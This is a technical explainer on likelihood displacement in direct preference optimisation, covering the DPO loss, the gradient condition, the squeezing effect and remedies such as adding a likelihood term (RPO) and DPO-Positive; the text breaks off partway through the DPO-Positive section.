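# Remedies for likelihood displacement in direct preference optimisation

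## What is likelihood displacement, and what must a remedy do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. It is usually the last stage of training a chat model, after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses token by token. DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better (the preferred response) and the other worse (the rejected response). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it, sampling new responses throughout. DPO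 instead minimises a single loss on a fixed set of pairs, with no reward model or sampling.

Likelihood displacement is a side effect of the DPO loss. Training often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. The loss still improves because the rejected responses fall further, so someone who watches only the loss won't notice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*, although several groups had already reported it. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses from before training to after, provided that training lowered the loss. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses gain whatever probability the two responses in a pair lose. Sometimes these are harmless rewordings, but sometimes they mean the opposite of what the pair was supposed to teach.

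### The DPO loss

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products get very small, so people work with logarithms, which can be added instead of multiplied. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response. If a 50-token response has a log-probability of −50, the average is −1 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.37 for each. A difference in log-probability corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a response whose log-probability falls by 10 becomes about 22,000 times less likely.

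DPO measures both responses against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model, so it starts at zero and turns negative when the response has lost ground. The margin is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response. Write y_w for the preferred response (the "winner"), y_l for the rejected one (the "loser"), π for the trained model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's. Then, for one pair:

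margin = [log π(y_w) − log π_ref(y_w)] − [log π(y_l) − log π_ref(y_l)]

DPO loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The engineer chooses the constant β (beta), often 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The best possible model for that objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of the response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then substituted this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model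 of comparisons in which the chance that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This makes DPO practical, because estimating that term takes a lot of computation. It also means that the loss depends on the two log-ratios only through the difference between them.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

A small example, with β = 0.1 and 50 tokens in each response, shows what this leaves undetermined. The table gives the starting point and two possible outcomes of training.

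| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred response | −50 | −60 | −50 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −52 | −92 | −82 |
| Log-ratio of preferred response | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Log-ratio of rejected response | 0 | −40 | −30 |
| Margin | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

In both outcomes β times the margin is 3, so DPO gives them the same loss, −log σ(3), or about 0.049. Yet the preferred response has become some 22,000 times less likely in outcome A, while its likelihood is unchanged in outcome B. Further training does nothing in particular to repair outcome A. The gradient of the loss, which drives training, carries a weight of β × σ(−β × margin), and this falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.005 in both outcomes.

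A loss built on the margin constrains the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, but not either one individually. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this under-specification in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. In some runs on a summarisation dataset, they found that both log-probabilities rose, which is unwelcome if the rejected response is something the model should never produce.

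A fall in the preferred response's probability matters even if the model would almost never have produced that response word for word. A response with a log-probability of −50 before training, for example, has a probability of only about 2 in 10²². But the same parameters set the probability of every other response, and answers worded like the preferred one tend to become less likely too. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used ChatGPT to reword the preferred responses and tracked the probabilities of the rewordings through DPO training. These fell faster than the probabilities of the originals, although the model never trained on the rewordings.

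### The gradient condition

Half of every DPO step pushes the preferred response up, so it is odd that the whole step can push it down. Yuan and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Write g_w for the gradient of log π(y_w) with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l for the gradient of log π(y_l). A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the quantity fastest. One DPO step moves the parameters by

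C × (g_w − g_l)

where C is a positive number, the step size times the weight from the previous paragraphs. A small move changes any quantity by roughly the inner product of the move with that quantity's gradient (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). With ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ for the inner product of the two gradients and ‖g_w‖² for the squared norm of g_w, that is, its inner product with itself:

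change in log π(y_w) ≈ C × (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

change in log π(y_l) ≈ C × (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

So the preferred response becomes more likely only if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is smaller than ‖g_w‖², which is the gradient condition. The rejected response becomes less likely only if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is smaller than ‖g_l‖². Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by C × ‖g_w − g_l‖². This is never negative, so the loss goes down whether or not the gradient condition holds.

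If ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5, a step changes the preferred response's log-probability by −C and the rejected response's by −4C. If that ratio holds for enough steps, the result is outcome A, where the preferred response's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected response's by 40. Outcome B is the borderline case, in which the inner product equals ‖g_w‖² throughout.

Equivalently, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients must be smaller than the length of g_w divided by the length of g_l. If they have the same length, the likelihood of the preferred response cannot fall, however closely the gradients align, so similarity alone does not break the condition. But if the cosine is 0.9, a rejected gradient just 12 per cent longer than the preferred one breaks it. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often the longer one.

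Responses that share most of their words have gradients that point in similar directions, and Yuan and colleagues worked out which words in the preferred response become less likely as a result. Suppose two verdicts on the mood of a tweet differ in a single word, the preferred "positive" against the rejected "negative", and then continue identically. At the differing word, DPO makes the preferred word more likely. After that, it pushes the same words up for one response and down for the other, in nearly the same context, so the pushes almost cancel. They don't cancel fully because the push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability. If the next word has probability 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2, so the shared word becomes less likely. The proof uses a simplified model and assumes that the shared words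 are more likely in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Under that assumption, a longer shared ending means a larger drop in the preferred response's likelihood.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, using tweets labelled positive or negative. The preferred response became more likely when the whole response was one word. It became less likely when both responses shared an ending ("sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement"), and its likelihood fell further with the longer ending. The cosine between the gradients matched the theory's predictions. It quickly turned negative for one-word responses, but it was positive for responses with a shared ending, and higher when that ending was longer.

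The condition describes one small step on one pair. Real training also takes steps on thousands of other pairs, and Razin and colleagues show that these can lower the likelihood of a preferred response even when the other pairs look nothing like it.

An older argument, which *MaPPO* (2025) summarises, suggests that some fall is inevitable, but it does not limit how far a remedy can raise the likelihood of the preferred responses in the training set. If the reference model has just gone through SFT on the preferred responses, its output distribution is close to theirs. The average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, which is never negative, so any change to the model's distribution lowers that average. This seems right, but the average covers everything the reference model might write, and it can fall even while the few thousand preferred responses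 in the training set become more likely.

### The squeezing effect

The gradient condition determines whether the preferred response becomes less likely, but not which responses become more likely. What Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect partly explains where the probability goes. Pushing down an unlikely response moves probability onto whatever was already most likely under the model.

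The cause is the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. A training step that pushes one token down lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gets the biggest increase. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. After a single large step (of size 1 in the scores), the probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The top token has gained 0.056, far more than the rejected token's entire starting probability of 0.01. Most of the gain came from the middle token, which lost about half its probability although it was in neither response.

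Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single prediction, the probability of the rejected token falls and that of the most likely other token rises. They describe everything else as a trend. The effect tends to be worse when the distribution is already peaked or when the rejected token was unlikely from the start. The second tendency matters because preference datasets often contain responses written by people or other models, and the model in training assigns such text low probability. The analysis is more complicated for a full response, where upward and downward pushes act together, and they leave the details to future work.

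Ren and Sutherland did look for the effect in full responses, though. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with at most 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, and tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Every kind became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they identified the token the model gave the highest probability at each position in each preferred response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90. DPO was concentrating probability on the most likely next token, and a sequence of such tokens is not necessarily a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suspect that this concentration helps explain why models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase.

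More recently, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reported the same pattern. DPO on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90, rejected responses by 26.35 and unrelated responses by even more, 27.55, while raising that of the model's most likely output by 5.85. In the same comparison, two alternative losses both ended with a margin of 8.48. Under one, preferred responses lost 0.95 and unrelated responses lost 7.82. Under the other, preferred responses gained 1.17 and unrelated responses lost only 1.42. These two results are milder versions of outcomes A and B, measured in a real model.

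*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, and traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply. It seems better to distinguish the two terms. Displacement is a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, whatever the cause. Squeezing is a mechanism that can operate even without preference pairs. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where negative updates on poorly rewarded samples sharpen the output distribution in the same way.

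### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. For example, displacement is harmless when the probability moves to a paraphrase of the preferred response.

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to the number of training examples or tokens, or to the SFT phase before DPO. To see whether it would still occur without such complications, Razin and colleagues used one prompt at a time and one-token answers. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. They gave three open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, a brief SFT phase, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with β at 0.1. They repeated this up to ten times with different prompts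 and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step, to rule out unstable training as the cause.

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every reported combination of model and token pair. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lower-case "yes", so the displacement was fairly benign. The displacement was more serious when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and after five steps "Yes", which was not in the training pair, had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three tokens that gained most in all eight retained runs.

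Each reported fall is the largest drop between any earlier and any later step of a run, so a token that rises and then slips back counts as having fallen. In four of the six combinations, the preferred token was more likely after 100 steps than before training, which would not count as displacement under the before-and-after definition. The shift towards the opposite meaning can also be brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens that gained most by step 25, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90 instead. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "No" and "Never" each appeared among the early gainers in only one of five runs.

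However, the effect appears in more than one training setup. In Gemma-2B without any SFT phase, training "No" over "Never" had raised "Yes" by 0.40 at step five in seven runs out of ten. With IPO, a related preference loss, "Yes" still gained the most on average in OLMo-1B at step 25. Real preference training usually passes over each pair once or a few times, so the early steps arguably matter most. The experiments establish that separating two similar answers can raise an answer of opposite meaning, but they are weaker evidence on how long it stays raised.

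Razin and colleagues' experiments appear to conflict with a proof by Yuan and colleagues that the preferred response's probability rises when responses are one token long. That proof assumes that only the last layer changes and that the hidden state (the internal vector from which the model computes its scores for the next token) stays fixed. Razin and colleagues prove much the same under that restriction, but in their experiments they train the whole model, so the hidden state changes too. The model scores each token by taking the inner product of the hidden state with that token's vector. DPO therefore moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are alike, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common.

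An example with made-up two-entry vectors shows how this can go wrong. The first entry represents agreement (negative for denial) and the second represents how ordinary the word is. Suppose "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−4, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 1). Then "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2). Moving the hidden state by that vector changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −6 and of "Yes" by +5. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has risen relative to both. In a real model, the step also adjusts the token vectors, which favours "No", and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. For every pair that Razin and colleagues report from their three models, the larger part of the difference vector was at right angles to the preferred token's vector, so unrelated or opposite tokens could benefit.

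Their analysis extends to longer responses, where the similarity of hidden states also matters, and it yields the CHES score, which measures how similar the model's hidden states are for the two responses. The practical concern is safety training, where both responses in a pair can be refusals of the same unsafe request, worded differently. Such pairs are the full-length counterpart of "No" and "Never", and Razin and colleagues found that DPO on data full of them made models refuse less often.

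### What a remedy can pass or fail

Most papers that propose a remedy report that the log-probability of preferred responses no longer falls. This is the easiest effect to measure, by comparing the log-probability under the reference model and the trained model, preferably on held-out pairs as well. Outcome B passes this test and outcome A fails it. There are at least three further tests, and a remedy that passes this one may fail any of them.

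One thing the pair's log-probabilities don't show is where the lost probability goes. In outcome B, the rejected response has lost 30 units of log-probability and some other response has gained that probability. With one-token answers, for example, a model might start with "No" at 0.50, "Never" at 0.40 and "Yes" at 0.10, and end with "No" at 0.50, "Never" at 0.01 and "Yes" at 0.49. The preferred token, "No", has lost nothing, yet almost half of the model's answers now mean the opposite. To catch this, an experimenter has to track responses outside the pair, including rewordings, unrelated answers and, above all, the responses the model now rates most likely. Even then the check is partial, because nobody can list every response that might have gained probability.

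Refusal behaviour needs to be tested separately, on text that the model generates. The log-probability of a refusal in the training set is a poor guide, because a deployed model generates its own answer and may start to comply even if the probability of that particular refusal has not fallen. Researchers usually sample answers to unsafe prompts and have a human or model judge count the refusals. On this test alone, a model that refuses everything would score well.

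So a remedy must also be judged on general quality, measured by win rates against another model's answers or scores on standard benchmarks. Quality can improve while the likelihood of preferred responses falls, and it can decline while that likelihood rises. DPO has often improved instruction-following and benchmark results despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues infer that in such settings the displacement may often be benign and need no remedy. A correction that keeps the preferred response likely could then have drawbacks without any benefit. The value of such a correction depends largely on the data. If a strong model or a human expert wrote the preferred responses, there is good reason to keep them likely. If both responses are samples from the model being trained, the preferred one may only be the better of two poor answers, and, as Yuan and colleagues concede, it is then unclear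 whether its probability should increase at all.

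## How does a likelihood term on the preferred response counter the fall?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so an obvious remedy is to add a term that depends on the preferred response alone. The usual choice is its negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log π(y_w), which is the quantity SFT minimises. With a weight η (eta) on this likelihood term, the loss for one pair becomes

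loss = −log σ(β × margin) + η × [−log π(y_w)]

Adding the likelihood term takes almost no extra computation, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, because DPO already computes log π(y_w) for the margin. The term acts throughout training, whether or not the preferred response has become less likely, unlike the corrections in DPOP and Cal-DPO, which depend on how much that response's likelihood has changed.

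### Effect on the two-outcome example

DPO gives outcomes A and B the same loss. The likelihood term separates them at any positive weight.

| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| NLL of preferred response | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Total loss with η = 0.005 | 0.943 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| Total loss with η = 0.1 | 5.693 | 6.049 | 5.049 |

Outcome B always has a lower loss than outcome A, by 10η. But with the small weight, outcome A's loss is still far below the reference model's, so a training run can drift towards A while the loss keeps falling. Outcome A has a higher loss than the reference model only when the weight is above about 0.064. A small likelihood term therefore penalises displacement but does not rule it out.

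The term also affects where the lost probability goes. When training adjusts only the token scores for a single prediction, a DPO step raises the preferred token's score, lowers the rejected token's score equally and leaves all other scores unchanged, because the two parts of the update cancel for those tokens. A likelihood step lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so the most probable competitor's score falls most. For the model that ended with "No" at 0.50, "Never" at 0.01 and "Yes" at 0.49, one likelihood step of size 1 on "No" raises it to about 0.73 and cuts "Yes" to about 0.26, reversing the squeezing effect. In a longer response, this happens at every position along the preferred response, but the term has no direct effect on how an answer continues once it departs from that response.

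### Effect on the gradient condition

Write c for the weight β × σ(−β × margin) that DPO puts on its step. With the likelihood term, a training step moves the parameters in proportion to

c × (g_w − g_l) + η × g_w

Taking the inner product with each gradient, as before, gives the two changes, up to the step size:

change in log π(y_w) ∝ (c + η) × ‖g_w‖² − c × ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

change in log π(y_l) ∝ (c + η) × ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − c × ‖g_l‖²

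The preferred response becomes more likely if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is smaller than (1 + η/c) × ‖g_w‖². Under DPO alone, the limit is ‖g_w‖². With β at 0.1, c is 0.05 at the start of training, so a weight η of 0.005 raises the limit by only a tenth.

In the earlier example, ‖g_w‖² was 4, ‖g_l‖² was 9 and the inner product was 5. A weight of 0.005 raises the limit on the inner product from 4 to 4.4, which is still below 5. The preferred response's likelihood therefore still falls at first, though 40 per cent more slowly for the same step size. Preventing the fall from the first step would require a weight above 0.0125.

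However, c shrinks as the margin grows, while η stays fixed. Once the margin reaches about 14, c is down to 0.02, the limit reaches 5 and the fall stops. If the gradients stayed constant, the preferred response would lose about 1.8 units of log-probability by that point, compared with 4.6 under DPO alone, and would return to its starting value at a margin of about 23. Real gradients change during training, so these numbers only illustrate an early dip and a later recovery. This timing is a drawback because, in the one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, answers of opposite meaning gained most in the first few steps, when a fixed weight has the least influence relative to DPO.

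By the second formula, the rejected response now becomes less likely only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g_l‖² divided by (1 + η/c). The likelihood term therefore tightens the limit for the rejected response while relaxing it for the preferred one, because teaching the model to write one response also teaches it, in part, to write similar ones. In the example, the rejected response would start to become more likely again at a margin of about 27.

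Raising β can't replace the likelihood term. Liu and colleagues note that β changes the size of the DPO step on a pair but leaves its direction at g_w − g_l, whereas the likelihood term changes the direction. If a pair fails the gradient condition, a larger β can make training on that pair level off at a smaller margin, but it can't make the preferred response's likelihood rise.

### Regularized Preference Optimization

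Liu and colleagues arrived at the same loss while working on a different problem, and called it Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). The problem was overoptimisation, in which a model learns to produce responses that score well under an imperfect reward but that people dislike. Many different rewards fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and some of them give a high score to a bad response that never appeared in the data.

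Their answer is pessimism. They look for the model that does best against an adversarially chosen reward, meaning the reward that makes the model look worst while still fitting the comparisons reasonably well. In symbols, the model π should maximise the smallest value, over all candidate rewards r, of

k × [average r of π's responses − average r of baseline responses − β × KL divergence of π from the reference model] + preference loss of r

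The constant k sets how much weight the adversary gives to lowering the model's reward compared with fitting the data. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the model's reward must be measured against a baseline, for which Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset. If a response has a high reward only because data is lacking, the adversary can lower that reward while fitting the data almost as well, so the model gains nothing by producing it.

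The likelihood term appears after three steps of algebra.

1. Under some regularity conditions on the set of rewards, the order of the two optimisations doesn't matter, so one can first find the best model for each reward and then look for the worst reward.
2. The best model for a given reward is the one from the derivation of DPO. Call its rescaling divisor Z. The model's reward minus the KL penalty is then β log Z, which leaves k × (β log Z − average r of the baseline) plus the preference loss.
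3. Substituting β × log-ratio + β log Z for the reward, as DPO does, cancels Z and turns the preference loss into the DPO loss. What remains of the bracket, apart from a constant, is the NLL of the baseline responses with weight k × β.

The penalty on the adversary's reward becomes the SFT loss on preferred responses when expressed in terms of the model's own probabilities.

A toy case with no prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c, shows the term's effect. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the reference model gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which is zero when π(b) is zero, for any positive π(a). A model that splits its answers evenly between a and c, the worst response, therefore minimises the loss. If −log π(a) is added to the loss with any positive weight,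 the only minimiser is a model that always answers a.

The example also shows a weakness that Liu and colleagues don't discuss at length. The ideal solution puts all the probability on response a, however small the weight is, so the weight matters only because real training stops early and responses share parameters. If the single comparison had been mislabelled, the same term would have trained the model to give response b every time.

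The formal guarantee is that the model's average true reward falls short of a chosen comparison model's by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. It rests on a coverage assumption that, for any candidate reward, the error on reward differences between the comparison model's responses and the baseline responses is at most some finite multiple of the error on reward differences between the paired responses in the dataset. In practice, this requires the preferred responses to include the kind of answer one hopes the model will give. The data need not cover bad answers, which would be impossible to list in full.

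The theorem also assumes an exact solution and a true reward that belongs to the candidate set and lies between 0 and some bound R. The shortfall includes a factor of (1 + exp(R))², about 22,000 when R is 5, so the theorem is more useful as a reason for the form of the loss than as a prediction about any particular model. The prescribed values of k and β each shrink like 1/√N, so the prescribed weight shrinks like 1/N. The weight can shrink because more data constrain the adversary more tightly. In their experiments, however, Liu and colleagues chose the weight by comparing results on validation data.

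Liu and colleagues retrained two chat models of about seven billion parameters, following the Zephyr series recipes. The "beta" model started from Mistral-7B and used UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 60,000 prompts. The "gemma" model started from Gemma-7B and used a mixture of about 7,000 pairs. The reported weight on the likelihood term was 0.005 for both. During training, preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability than under DPO. They claim only that this alleviated displacement.

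The effect on quality was smaller. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, with GPT-4 as judge and 150 usable verdicts per series, RPO beat DPO by 56 to 44 per cent in the beta series and by 54 to 46 in the gemma series. The standard error is about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from a draw. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 judges a model's answers to be better than GPT-4's own on 805 prompts, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. RPO raised the beta model's length-controlled win rate from 21.15 per cent under DPO to 23.28, but the gemma model's only from 15.36 to 15.51. Without the length correction, the beta model's gain was larger, from 17.27 to 21.01, which suggests that some of the uncorrected gain came from longer answers.

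The formula's weight is k × β, but it is unclear whether 0.005 was k or the whole weight. If it was k, the limit in the gradient condition rose by just 1 per cent at the start. If it was the whole weight, the rise depends on β. The training settings list an "eta" of 0.01 for the beta series and 0.05 for gemma, which is probably a misprint for β, since the text gives 0.005 for both series. With those values of β, the limit doubled for the beta model and rose by a fifth for the gemma model. It seems likelier that 0.005 was the whole weight, given how far the log-probability curves moved apart, and this would fit the weaker result on gemma. But the two series also differed in starting model and dataset, so we can't confirm this by comparing them.

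### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The abbreviation RPO is confusing because Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, or Iterative RPO, at about the same time, with the R standing for "reasoning". Their method also adds the NLL of the preferred response to DPO, but it averages the NLL over the tokens of the response and repeats the whole procedure several times on fresh samples from the model. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a model trained to evaluate other models' answers, calls the weight of its likelihood term "RPO α".

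Pang and colleagues worked with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from 2023, and three sets of questions with known answers: GSM8K (grade-school maths), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and MATH (competition problems). For each GSM8K question, they sampled 30 worked solutions from the model and paired those that reached the right final answer, as preferred responses, with those that didn't, as rejected responses. They used up to ten pairs per question, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000. After training, they sampled again from the new model, which also became the reference model for the next round.

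Their first round directly tests the likelihood term, because they also ran plain DPO on the same pairs and plain SFT on the preferred responses. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

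On GSM8K, the likelihood term raised accuracy by more than 11 points to 73.1%, a far larger gain than in any of the chat experiments. Later rounds of training raised it to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses before DPO, instead of adding the term, gave an accuracy of only 60.3%, and the log-probability of those responses fell even faster. With the term, their log-probability rose, and accuracy was 73.1% with or without the earlier fine-tuning.

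Pang and colleagues suggest that preventing the fall may explain the better accuracy, but in their experiments the likelihood term may have helped mainly because imitating correct solutions is useful in itself. On ARC-Challenge, SFT alone gained 2 points, DPO alone gained 5 and the combination gained 7. On GSM8K, the separate gains of 9.6 and 6.2 points add up to most of the combined 17.5, and on MATH, SFT alone gave nearly all the improvement. The term also improved accuracy on ARC-Challenge and MATH even though plain DPO did not make the preferred responses less likely (their log-probability barely rose), so it was not correcting displacement there.

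As expected from the gradient formulas, SFT alone on correct GSM8K solutions raised the log-probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, because the two share most of their steps. The combined loss raised the log-probability of correct solutions and lowered that of wrong ones.

These conditions were favourable for a likelihood term because the preferred responses had verifiably correct answers and the model had written nearly all of them itself. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary for responses from other sources, or how well the method would work on open-ended instructions with no clear best answer.

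### Weights on sums and weights on averages

Liu and colleagues applied a weight of 0.005 to the NLL of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Pang and colleagues applied a weight of 1 to the average NLL per token. The two weights are therefore equivalent for a response of 200 tokens. In general, a weight of α on the average corresponds to η = α divided by the response length in the gradient condition.

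Pang and colleagues tried weights from 0.25 to 2 for the likelihood term, and *Atla Selene Mini* chose 1 over 0.5 for an eight-billion-parameter model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got its best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. Its formula does not divide the likelihood term by response length, but the experiment almost certainly used a per-token average. At a weight of 0.5, the term was about as large at the start of training as the DPO loss, which always starts at 0.693. The negative log-likelihood must therefore have been about 1.4, which is plausible for one token but impossible for a typical chat response as a whole.

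| Experiment | Form of the NLL | Weight chosen | Same weight on a sum, for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, chat | Sum | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, maths, science and code | Average | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Pang and colleagues | Average | 1 | 0.005 |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* | Average (inferred) | 0.03 | 0.00015 |

Even on a common scale, the best weight for general chat in the 2026 sweep is about 30 times smaller than the one Pang and colleagues chose for reasoning. With β at 0.1, a weight of 0.00015 would raise the limit in the gradient condition by 0.3 per cent at the start of training. A term that weak can hardly prevent early displacement, so the best setting for AlpacaEval 2 was close to no correction. This fits Razin and colleagues' suggestion that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction-following. A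 weight tuned on a chat benchmark is therefore a poor guide to preventing catastrophic displacement.

If the likelihood term averages log-probabilities over tokens while DPO still sums them, long responses get the weakest protection. With β at 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the average, the limit in the gradient condition rises by 40 per cent for a 50-token response but by only 4 per cent for a 500-token one. Yet Yuan and colleagues' analysis predicts larger falls when two responses share a longer ending. Averaging the log-probabilities inside the DPO loss as well removes the imbalance, because the length cancels from the ratio of the two weights on g_w. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines a length-normalised DPO loss with an SFT term in this way. Preferred responses stayed near their reference probability while the probability of rejected responses fell by a factor of about 1.2 million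 per token, which is an extreme version of outcome B.

### What too large a weight costs

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues against the likelihood term. The upward push on the preferred response has a total weight of c + η, where c comes from the DPO loss and η from the likelihood term. As training succeeds, c goes to zero but η does not, so the run gradually turns into SFT on the preferred responses. The likelihood term does not refer to the reference model, so it keeps raising the preferred response's probability even after that probability has returned to its original level, and the model may overfit.

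They add that with the common settings of β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the likelihood term outweighs DPO at least tenfold from the beginning. This is true when the term is summed over tokens, as in their loss, but not when it is averaged, as in the NLL of Pang and colleagues, where the weight of 1 comes from. On a 200-token response, the averaged term starts at a tenth of DPO's weight and overtakes it only when the margin reaches about 29.

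To show how sensitive the loss is to the likelihood term's weight, Cho and colleagues mapped it for a single pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the map looked much like DPO's, with the lowest losses wherever the rejected response's probability was near zero. At 1, the loss also favoured a high probability for the preferred response, and at 10 the likelihood term dominated. They then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, with a weight of 1. The preferred responses' probability rose towards 100 per cent, and the KL divergence from the reference model became large. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect, but a model trained with almost any SFT loss would memorise a few hundred examples after 100 passes, and the model trained with plain DPO also drifted far from the reference in the same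 test.

In Cho and colleagues' ordinary training runs, adding the term with a weight of 1 changed scores little. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, scores rose from 25.25 to 25.95 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 72.73 to 73.53 for the seven-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, the smaller model's score fell from 27.45 to 26.91. They ran each configuration only once, and differences of less than a point on tests of this size are within the noise.

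The GSM8K result is hard to reconcile with the 11 points that Pang and colleagues gained on the same benchmark. Model size may explain part of the gap, and the source of the data probably does too. Cho and colleagues trained on a ready-made dataset, while Pang and colleagues used correct solutions sampled from the model itself. The results from Liu and colleagues fall in between. With an averaged NLL at a weight of 0.2, their Gemma model scored 49.9 on GSM8K against 45.3 for DPO, but the two tied at 54.2 on a basic Python benchmark, and DPO was ahead by 0.2 on the harder half of ARC. A likelihood term trains the model to imitate whatever responses the dataset labels as preferred, so how heavily the term can be weighted depends on how good those responses are.

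## Can the correction depend on how far the preferred response has fallen?

A likelihood term with a fixed weight has the same strength whether the preferred response's log-probability has fallen or risen by 20 units. Several remedies instead compare this log-probability with its value under the reference model throughout training and adjust the strength of the correction to match, again with almost no extra computation.

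### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, the loss for one pair is

DPOP loss = −log σ(β × [margin − λ × fall])

fall = max(0, log π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_w))

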